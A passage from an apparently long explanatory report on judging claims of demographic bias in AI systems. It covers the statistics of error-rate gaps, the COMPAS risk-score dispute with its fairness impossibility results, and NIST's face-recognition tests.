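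The two pedestrian studies are also less independent than they look, because Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues. Those labels covered 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, and any mistakes in them would affect both studies. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used different labels and got mixed results. The detector found lighter-skinned people more easily in well-lit scenes and showed no significant difference in dim ones. But when the researchers kept only the pictures whose labellers all agreed on skin tone, the detector did better on darker skin by almost every measure.

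Jie Zhang, one of the King's College researchers, said carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their software has the same biases. That is reasonable to suspect about children, since small people are harder for any camera to pick up, but it was not a safe inference about skin tone, because results differed among the eight open-source detectors. The tests also used single photographs, whereas many driverless cars use radar or laser sensors as well as cameras and capture a pedestrian in a series of images.

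News stories about the first version are still in circulation. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has an entry for them in its database of AI incidents, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023). The entry classifies the study as an incident involving harm to persons, on the grounds that the harm "is either occurring or highly plausible". No car hit anyone in the study. Anyone who counts such entries to show how often AI injures people will be counting a laboratory test of software that no carmaker was known to use, including a result that its authors have since revised.

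## Whether the gap exceeds what chance and selection produce

A gap measured with the right software and the right definition of an error can still be due to chance. If a program errs on 5% of cases in the long run, fewer than one in five samples of 100 cases will contain exactly five errors. Even if the software works equally well on two groups, their error rates in samples of that size will usually differ, so a measured gap needs to be compared with how large a difference chance can produce.

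### The standard error

The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For an error rate p measured on n independent cases, it is:

√[p(1 − p) / n]

With a rate of 5% and 100 cases, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Halving it takes 400 cases, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

A difference between two groups picks up chance variation from both, so its standard error is larger than either group's own:

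√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose a program errs on 25 of 500 cases from group A (5%) and on 40 of 500 from group B (8%). The gap is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.56 points. Researchers usually report a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, because about 95% of ranges built this way contain the true value. Here the range runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so the data are consistent both with no gap and with one twice as large as measured.

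By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when there is no real gap. The difference in the example narrowly misses that threshold.

Some of the best-known gaps are much larger than chance would produce. In *Gender Shades*, the error rate of IBM's program was about 34 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Even with 100 people in each group, the standard error of that difference would have been under 5 points, about a seventh of the gap. Chance is a serious possible explanation when the gap is small, when a group is small, or when a researcher has compared many groups.

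### The largest gap among many groups

Suppose a program has a true error rate of 5% for each of ten groups, and a researcher tests it on 100 cases from each. The worst group might come out at 9% and the best at 2%. On average the two differ by about 6.7 points, which is 3.078 standard errors, although every group has the same true rate. The multiplier depends on the number of groups, and Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, give a table of the values. Applied to a true rate of 5%, they produce these average differences between best and worst:

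| Number of groups | Multiplier | With 100 cases per group | With 1,000 cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 2.059 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 6 | 2.534 | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 3.078 | 6.7 points | 2.1 points |

Morla and colleagues test how language models handle job applications, loans and emergency patients, submitting each profile under six names that signal different combinations of race and sex. In an early draft, they compared the spread of scores across the six names with the difference between two runs of the same request. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they mistook for substantial disparity. They later proved that chance alone would make it about 2.25 times as large.

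The final version compares the spread across six names with the spread that six repeats would produce. It also shuffles the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled averages differ as much as the real ones. Four results remained after these checks, all small and all in hiring. In each, the names of white men scored lowest.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the common measures of disparity across groups all come out too high on average. These include the difference between the best and worst group, the ratio between them, and the average distance from the mean. When Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 simulated people into a growing number of equal groups, the exaggeration grew. A researcher who compares 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a program's disparities are larger across language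 than across age when the true disparities are the same.

For one summary, the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues worked out exactly how large the exaggeration is. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups. The correction is to subtract that average:

corrected variance = observed variance − (SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²) / K

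In the example of ten equal groups, each squared standard error is 4.75, so the observed variance will average 4.75, and subtracting 4.75 corrects it to zero on average. If the observed variance were 9, the corrected variance would be 4.25, and the typical distance of a group from the mean would fall from 3 points to about 2.

The uncertainty range needs a further correction. Researchers often estimate this range by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from their own data. Resampling adds random variation to what the original sample already contained, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much as in the single correction. They tested this on 100 simulated groups of equal size for which a program was equally accurate. In 1,000 trials, neither the uncorrected 95% ranges nor those with the single correction ever contained the true variance, while the double-corrected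 ranges contained it 99.7% of the time.

They then trained a program on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The usual method seemed to show with high certainty that the program was better at spotting high earners in some racial and age groups than in others. With the double correction, the ranges for those differences included zero, so there may have been no gap. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, about 15 people.

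Critics can fairly cite this work, since it shows that standard tools exaggerate disparity. But it doesn't support the idea that outrage causes the exaggeration, because a researcher who hoped to find no disparity would get the same inflated figure. The upward bias also doesn't affect a simple difference between two groups chosen in advance, such as the black and white speakers in the speech recognition study.

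### Many measurements of few people

The standard error formula assumes that the cases are independent. They often aren't, because a program that fails on one photograph of a person is more likely to fail on another. Suppose a test uses 20 photographs of each of 50 people and finds an error rate of 5%. If the 1,000 photographs were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. To allow for the repeats, statisticians multiply the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of photographs per person and r is the correlation between errors on the same person. If r is 0.3, the multiplier is 6.7, so the 1,000 photographs are worth about 150 independent ones and the standard error is 1.8 points.

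The speech recognition study had thousands of clips but only 73 black and 42 white speakers. Its gap still looks too large to be chance. If each speaker counts as one observation and speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 (a guess), the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03. The measured gap was 0.16.

The danger is greater with chatbots because a researcher can repeat a question thousands of times for a few dollars. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked language models to rate patients' pain and choose painkillers, varying only the patient's race and sex. In their larger study, they averaged the repeated answers and counted each medical case once. One of their two sets had only six cases. Their test calculates how often chance would make the differences lean as strongly in one direction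 as they did. With six cases, that probability can't fall below 2 in 64, or 3.1%, however many times the models answer.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model's answer changes when the same question is repeated. One small model, ministral-3, gave different answers about strong opioids in 17% of pairs of identical requests, and in 19% of pairs where the patient's race or sex differed. Most of that 19% is therefore the model's ordinary inconsistency, so a headline saying that race or sex altered one recommendation in five would be misleading.

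### Many comparisons

Ten groups make 45 pairs. If a researcher tests every pair at the usual 5% level and no real gap exists, about two of the 45 will look significant on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each pair must pass at about the 0.1% level.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a study more likely to miss real gaps. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a certain gap in a single comparison. Correcting for ten comparisons lowers that chance to about 50%, and correcting for 45 lowers it to about 32%. To get back to 80% with 45 comparisons, the study would need more than twice as many cases. A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It misses fewer real gaps but lets a few more false ones through. A researcher who names one main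 comparison beforehand doesn't need to correct for it, so the chance of detecting that gap stays at 80%.

Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study, and 25 were significant before correction. None remained significant when they controlled the false discovery rate across the whole study. When they corrected within each model's results instead, six remained significant, and in all six the model gave a black patient a higher pain rating or more opioids than a white man. An author who wanted a headline could have reported "AI favours black patients" or chosen another of the 25 results.

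Even careful researchers have some freedom in choosing which statistical comparisons to correct together. Morla and colleagues changed this choice after seeing that their original plan would count some data twice. They disclosed that four results survived correction under the new rule, six under the old one and three under a stricter one.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats choosing groups after seeing the data as a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The paper focuses mainly on people who use this freedom to hide unfairness, for instance by choosing the grouping or measure with the smallest gap. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't catch them, because it only makes gaps harder to find.

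### Real gaps that a small sample misses

A test can also fail to find a gap that exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect 5% against 8%, the answer is about 1,060 cases per group. Smaller tests do much worse:

| Cases in each group | Chance of detecting 5% against 8% |
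|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 500 | 49% |
| 1,060 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 97% |

These must be cases that count toward the error rate being compared. A researcher comparing how often a medical program misses sick people needs 1,060 sick patients in each group, which means 10,600 patients per group if one in ten is sick.

This problem is worst for minority groups, because a test drawn from the general population will contain few of their members. With 100 cases from a minority and unlimited data on everyone else, the chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points is only about 20%. A significant result from such a test will also overstate the gap, because the measured gap must exceed about 5 points to count as significant. If researchers publish only their significant results, small studies will therefore overstate even real gaps.

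*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports that the same planted gap of 15 percentage points was detected in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a program rejects half of all applicants, the chance that it rejects all four members of a small group is 1 in 16. That is above 5%, so even rejecting all four isn't significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and rejection rates.

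"Not statistically significant" doesn't mean "no gap". Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show this with simulated patients. Their program had an average gap of 11 points between age groups, which was not significant for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, too few for the test to reliably detect gaps smaller than about 33 points. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit's output looks the same whether there is no gap or the group is too small to detect one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such a result unresolved. It suggests collecting more data, combining small groups, or examining how the program reaches its decisions.

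A good report of a null result gives the size of the gap it rules out. Young and Matthews found that 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings, in their main set of 50 cases, were smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Their evidence on opioids was weaker. Their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, and they describe the opioid results as "no detected difference, not proof of none". Customers learn very little when a company announces that it found no significant gap but doesn't give the size of its groups.

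### Tenfold, or nine in 10,000

A gap that is clearly more than chance can be expressed as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a program wrongly matches 0.01% of pairs in group A and 0.1% in group B. The second rate is ten times the first, and the difference is nine errors per 10,000 pairs.

The absolute gap is the right figure for estimating how much harm a system will do, because the number of extra errors depends on it. A gap of nine errors in 10,000 can be trivial at an office door but serious in searches of a large police database.

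The ratio is the right figure for judging how evenly a program works or finding what is wrong with it. A tenfold difference suggests a specific fault, such as missing training data, even if errors are rare. The ratio is also useful when nobody knows yet how widely customers will use the program, and it shows whether an improvement reached everyone. If the developer halves both error rates, the absolute gap halves too, but group B's error rate is still ten times as high.

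A ratio depends on whether the writer counts errors or successes. If a program is correct 99.99% of the time for group A and 99.9% for group B, its error rates are 0.01% and 0.1%, a tenfold gap, but the ratio of its success rates is almost exactly 1. A vendor can therefore hide the tenfold gap by comparing success rates. The absolute gap is 0.09 percentage points in either case.

Ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. Suppose a test with 10,000 pairs from each group finds one error for group A and ten for group B. The 95% range for the ratio would run from about 1.3 to 78, and if group A had no errors, the ratio would be infinite. With a million pairs from each group and the same error rates, the range would be about 8 to 12. A reader who sees "ten times as many errors" needs the error counts to judge how reliable the ratio is, and a writer who has both rates can print them.

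### What researchers don't publish

Nobody has good evidence on how much selective publication distorts research on AI bias, but the problem is well documented in other fields. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed studies whose proposals had all passed peer review. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up, so much of the selection happened before any editor or journalist saw the work.

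Ghosh and Wilson's ten-year review did not test for publication bias. It covered only published papers and does not count those that found no bias. It does show selection in what researchers chose to study. Many studied gender because labelled data were easy to get, and 58 of the 189 papers covered nothing else. The review also found that 163 papers offered a new way to remove bias or a new benchmark. Researchers with a new remedy need a bias to test it on, which gives them a professional reason, unrelated to outrage, to look for one.

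*Whose fairness?* (2026) is broader, covering 692 publications, but it maps which countries, institutions and authors produce the research, so it can't show which results are missing. It finds that the United States leads in every area.

A direct test would check whether small published studies report larger effects than big ones, as they will if researchers hide small studies that find nothing. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated review of how well people and AI work together, runs this test. In October 2026 it found no significant sign of the pattern in studies of whether people and AI together outperform either alone. In studies of whether AI improves people's own performance, smaller experiments did report larger effects, though a second method found no missing studies. No comparable test for demographic performance gaps appears to exist, and one would be hard to run because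 studies of AI bias measure so many different things.

Repeat studies are the next best evidence, but few exist. Vohra and Ravikiran came closest to a replication when they checked a finding from a benchmark on charitable aid. In the original, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some when they ranked requests side by side. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran found that models rated applicants with black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the published advantage of 0.090, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction. They found no ranking penalty, but they could rule out one as large as the original only in hiring, not in lending or medicine. When they reran the original aid requests on their own models, both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

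An effect that first drew attention because it was large often shrinks when the test is repeated. But Vohra and Ravikiran also switched from charity to hiring and used different models, so selection is only one possible explanation. They also found that being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference, or more.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that small changes to the prompts from earlier tests of gender bias often shifted or reversed the measured bias. In their own tests of six models, prompts that drew attention to gender made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Asking a model to choose a pronoun also tended to show more bias than measuring the probability it gave to each one. These tests measure stereotypes, not error rates, but they show that a researcher can choose from many defensible versions of a test.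 A selective author could stop at the version that gave the better story without hiding any data.

The recent null results don't settle the matter either. Young and Matthews reused 50 cases from an older study that had found significant differences in the treatment GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended, but they tested different models, so the older finding may have been true of the older models. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) gave ten models moral choices set in an imagined nuclear apocalypse and found that their biases differed, sometimes in opposite directions. It warns against assuming that a bias in one model exists in the others, or that one null result means they are all unbiased.

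## Whether unequal error rates mean unfair treatment

A gap can be too large to be chance and still not show that a system treats anyone unfairly. The best-known dispute over this is about COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending that Zhai and Krajcik counted as a false alarm. American courts have used its scores to help decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence people. In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the software was "biased against blacks". Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the software was unbiased. Both used the same counts and did the arithmetic correctly.

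### Risk scores in Broward County

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a survey of more than 130 questions. The score doesn't use race. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and searched court and jail records for new arrests. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" and counted a defendant as reoffending if a new crime led to a jail booking within two years.

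| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| **False positive rate** | **44.8%** | **23.5%** |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| **False negative rate** | **28.0%** | **47.7%** |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have been rated low risk.

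Northpointe instead compared reoffending rates among defendants rated higher risk, which were 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. This rate is the software's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV). Northpointe argued that the two rates were close enough for a rating to mean the same thing for both groups.

ProPublica sometimes confused the two calculations. In its reply to Northpointe, it wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of the black defendants rated higher risk and 23% of the white ones. Those figures are actually the shares of defendants who did not reoffend but were rated higher risk. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 37% of the black ones and 41% of the white ones did not reoffend, so by that measure the software did slightly worse on white defendants. A later article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, stated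 that white defendants with low-risk ratings were far more likely to face new charges than black defendants with similar ratings. By ProPublica's own counts, the rates were 29% for white defendants and 35% for black ones. Both mistakes would lead a reader to think that a rating understated the danger from white defendants, which Northpointe had denied.

### The criminologists' rejoinder

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) confirmed Northpointe's main point in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. They found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, and that the rates were similar at the other scores. Statisticians call such a score calibrated, meaning that a judge can interpret it without knowing the defendant's race.

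Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, went further and accused ProPublica of "faulty statistics and data analysis". They worried that the report would scare politicians away from risk scores, which they thought could help reduce the prison population. In their reanalysis of 5,278 defendants, COMPAS gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend about 70% of the time when both were black and 69% when both were white.

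Flores and colleagues raise some good objections. ProPublica had concluded that the link between scores and reoffending differed by race, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Flores and colleagues wrote that, with a sample of over 10,000, only someone engaged in "data torturing" would call that a finding.

They also complained that Northpointe had designed these scores for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. But Broward County used the scores before trial, so ProPublica was testing them as the county used them. If the scores were unsuitable for that purpose, that was a reason to criticise the county.

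Flores and colleagues objected to combining medium and high scores, but counting only high scores doesn't remove the gap either. When they combined the two, the false positive rates were 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When they counted only high scores, the rates were 14% and 5%. The absolute gap fell from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio between the rates rose from about two to nearly three.

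Flores and colleagues still reported "no evidence of racial bias" because they used a definition from educational and psychological testing. Under that definition, a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. COMPAS passed, but a difference in false positive rates, however large, would not have counted as bias.

### The mistake nobody noticed

ProPublica's data did contain a serious mistake, which its critics had missed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates on which the county had scored people. ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so it could follow someone for two years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. ProPublica correctly dropped people with later scores if they had not reoffended, but it kept 998 who had. Removing them changes some of the results a lot and others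 hardly at all:

| | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Precision, black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Precision, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate, black defendants | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 47.7% | 48.8% |

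ProPublica's central finding still holds. The false positive rates could not change because they cover only people who did not reoffend, and all 998 extra people had reoffended. The false negative rates barely changed because COMPAS had scored the extra people much like the other reoffenders.

The mistake had made COMPAS look better. In the corrected data, 48% of the people rated higher risk did not reoffend, compared with 39% in the original data. Barenstein points out that Northpointe had used the faulty data in its reply, as had Flores and colleagues. Many researchers had also used it to test new definitions of fairness. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had put the data online.

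### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a gap in error rates like the one ProPublica reported follows from the equal precision that Northpointe cited in its defence. This is because an equation links a group's two error rates to its precision and its base rate (how common the predicted outcome is in that group).

In a group of N people with a base rate of p, pN people reoffend. The software misses a share of them equal to the false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people.

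Precision fixes the number of wrong flags. If 60% of flagged people reoffend, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both of two groups, but 50% of group A reoffend and only 40% of group B:

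| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | **43%** | **29%** |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the program flags more people in that group and, at the same precision, flags more of them wrongly. Group A also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. This happens even though the program has no hidden fault that affects only group A.

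Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, its average for reoffenders is the same in both groups, and so is its average for people who don't reoffend. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Even coming close to meeting them requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The proof also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer. Later researchers have extended it, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

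In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, only a perfect program could have given both groups the same precision and the same error rates, so a gap alone does not show that COMPAS was defective. Critics who say this are right, and ProPublica later reported the mathematical result itself.

The size of the gap, however, depends on how accurate the software is. If the program in the example had a precision of 90%, with everything else the same, its false positive rates would be about 7% and 5%. Group A's rate would still be one and a half times group B's, but the absolute gap would shrink from 14 points to about 2. COMPAS got only about 65% of its predictions right. A vendor with a weak product can't blame the whole gap on base rates if a more accurate product would have wrongly flagged far fewer people.

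The base rates don't fully account for the relative gap either. If precision and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the base rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. It was higher mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which tends to happen when a single cut-off is used and one group has higher scores overall.

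ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites a statistical model that adjusts for whether defendants went on to reoffend. In that model, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating than white defendants of the same sex with similar ages and criminal histories. Adjusting for reoffending does not remove the effect of base rates, although ProPublica thought it had dealt with them. A false positive rate already compares only people who did not reoffend, and the identity shows that base rates can produce a gap among them.

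Comparisons that adjust for age and criminal history are more informative. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adjusts for characteristics such as criminal history, location and socioeconomic status, and reports that black defendants' scores were still 12% to 19% higher than other people's. Since COMPAS doesn't use race, the remaining difference presumably comes from survey answers that vary with race. Whether the software should use those answers depends on what they predict.

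### Which rate to equalise

When base rates differ, somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and sets out the drawbacks of each choice.

A court could require equal precision and equal false positive rates, and accept unequal false negative rates. To lower group A's false positive rate to 29% while keeping precision equal, the program in the example would have to miss 57% of group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. In the Broward County data, the same approach would raise the share of black reoffenders rated low-risk from 28% to about 70%.

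A court could instead equalise both error rates and let precision differ, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each race. ProPublica reported that when Chouldechova did this with the COMPAS scores, precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. Under these cut-offs, a black defendant would need a higher score than a white one to count as high risk.

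Corbett-Davies and colleagues object that this treats equally risky people differently because of their race. Kleinberg and colleagues point out a practical problem. If a score means different things for different groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to take group membership into account. A judge who knew the scores were uncalibrated might read them differently for black and white defendants, and so undo the correction.

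In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He says that talk of a "tradeoff" between them and calibration assumes that both capture something important. If only calibration matters morally, the impossibility result is no reason for regret.

But a defendant who would not have reoffended is more likely to stay in jail if he belongs to a group in which more people reoffend, though he has no control over what they do. Chouldechova considers a simple case in which a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the average extra punishment for black defendants compared with white defendants is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a rating that added ten months would give these black defendants sentences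 about two months longer, on average, than those of their white counterparts. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

Which error matters most also depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and calibration for a risk score that a doctor reads. Some probation services use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, and there a false positive may benefit the person flagged.

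This is persuasive, but it doesn't remove the conflict within a single decision. A wrong decision to release someone can also hurt people, including victims from the defendant's own neighbourhood. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) adds that equal error rates often benefit one group while equal precision benefits the other. It finds that when people change their behaviour in response to the algorithm, satisfying both criteria would require different rewards or penalties for people with the same classification, which many people would also call unfair.

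Courts can also reduce the harm each mistake does. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest replacing money bail with something like electronic monitoring, so that nobody goes to jail needlessly. The false positive rates would stay unequal, but a false positive would do the defendant much less harm.

Calling COMPAS biased because of its false positive rates, or unbiased because its scores are calibrated, involves a moral choice about which errors matter.

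### Arrests are a poor record of crime

Both sides also measured reoffending by arrests, which is doubtful because the police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, that group will have a higher recorded base rate of reoffending even if its members commit no more crime.

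Checking calibration can't reveal this problem. Suppose a score of 7 means a 60% chance of arrest for both black and white defendants, but the police arrest 90% of black reoffenders and only 75% of white ones. The true chance of reoffending at that score is then 67% for black defendants and 80% for white defendants. The score predicts arrests equally well for both groups but overstates black defendants' risk of reoffending relative to white defendants'. The hospital risk score had a similar fault, because it predicted spending rather than illness.

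Nobody knows exactly how large the distortion is. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences. Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problem by counting only arrests for violent crime, but the paper finds that the likelihood of arrest varies with the offender's race there too. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova used two sets of real criminal justice data to show that even small biases in arrest records could call a conclusion about fairness into question. Both ProPublica's accusation and Northpointe's defence are open to this problem.

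Policing can also distort the information that goes into a score. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a constructed example of two groups, where 3% of the people in each group are violent. In the more heavily policed group, more of the harmless people have risk factors on their records. The same program has a precision above 50% in the less policed group and 11% in the other. The true base rates are identical, so the impossibility result does not justify this gap.

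Unequal base rates may explain why a gap in error rates exists without justifying it. Someone who uses them to defend a program needs to show that they reflect what people did and not just whom the police caught.

### Why face matching is different

Differences in base rates are a much weaker excuse for gaps in face matching. In a laboratory test, the base rate is the share of photo pairs that show the same person, and the tester can make it the same for every group. Equal base rates are one of the two exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues identified, so software that works equally well on everyone can have equal error rates and equal precision across groups.

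Face matching can also come much closer to the other exception, perfect prediction. Whether two photographs show the same person is already settled when the software compares them, unlike what a defendant will do. The tenfold and hundredfold gaps in false matches that NIST reported in 2019 therefore need another explanation, such as the training data.

Base rates can still affect how often a match is wrong. Suppose the police database contains half of the people they search for from one group and a tenth of those from another. Even if the software makes errors at the same rates for both groups, a match will be wrong more often for the second, because more of the searches are for people who aren't in it. The police have good reason to treat those matches with more caution, but the difference in base rates does not make the software more likely to confuse two strangers.

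The same reasoning applies to speech recognition, since a clip has a correct transcript whoever is speaking. Medical software that predicts who will develop a disease faces the same conflict as COMPAS if the disease is more common in one group. A program that checks X-rays for a collapsed lung is closer to face matching, because the lung has already collapsed or it hasn't. If the program misses more collapsed lungs in women, the condition being more common in men would not explain why.

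## Whether newer systems have closed the gaps

Baker's complaint that people keep quoting results for outdated software applies fairly to some of the best-known studies. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ all changed the programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested in 2017, and the chatbots that gave race-based medical advice in 2023 are no longer available. But an old result misleads people only if newer software does better. Face recognition is the best place to check this, because NIST has tested new algorithms by demographic group since 2019.

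### Two readings of the 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth instead and included only 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration.

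The gaps of 10 to more than 100 times were in false positive rates. In the application portraits, these rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had higher rates than men, though sex made less difference than race. Children and old people had higher rates than the middle-aged.

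False negatives, or missed matches, followed a different pattern. Black and white people had the lowest rates in the mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment. In the poorer-quality border-crossing photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Some of that gap therefore comes from the photography, and a better recognition algorithm might not remove it.

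Some search algorithms were exceptions, with no detectable gap in false positives. NIST said in its press release that the most equitable search algorithms were among the most accurate, and quoted Grother's warning that "it is usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms".

Headline writers made such statements anyway. The Telegraph's headline the next day began "'Racist and Sexist' Facial Recognition Cameras". HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology* referred to the technology as a whole. Security Magazine's *NIST Study Says Facial Recognition Can be Biased* (2019) was worded more carefully, since "can be" allows for the exceptions.

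These headlines relied on NIST's finding that most of the algorithms had gaps. In that count, a university prototype has the same weight as a product used at airports. Anyone can submit an algorithm, and the worst ones in the study missed up to 99% of true matches.

ITIF objected to the Telegraph's headline and examined only top-ranked algorithms. For database searches, it started with the 20 algorithms that had missed the fewest people in an earlier NIST test and kept the ten for which NIST had published results by race and sex. For comparisons of two photographs, it took the top 20 on NIST's leaderboard in January 2020 and kept 17. This is a reasonable way to find out what a careful buyer could get. But ITIF chose the search algorithms because they missed few people, and an algorithm can miss few people and still produce more false matches for some groups than for others.

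ITIF also overstated what it found. Its summary describes differences between groups as "undetectable" in the most accurate search algorithms, but NIST had said this only about false positives, and only for some of those algorithms. By ITIF's own account, at least six of its ten algorithms had a higher false positive rate for black men than for white men at one threshold and a lower rate at another. Those differences were detectable, though they did not consistently favour one group.

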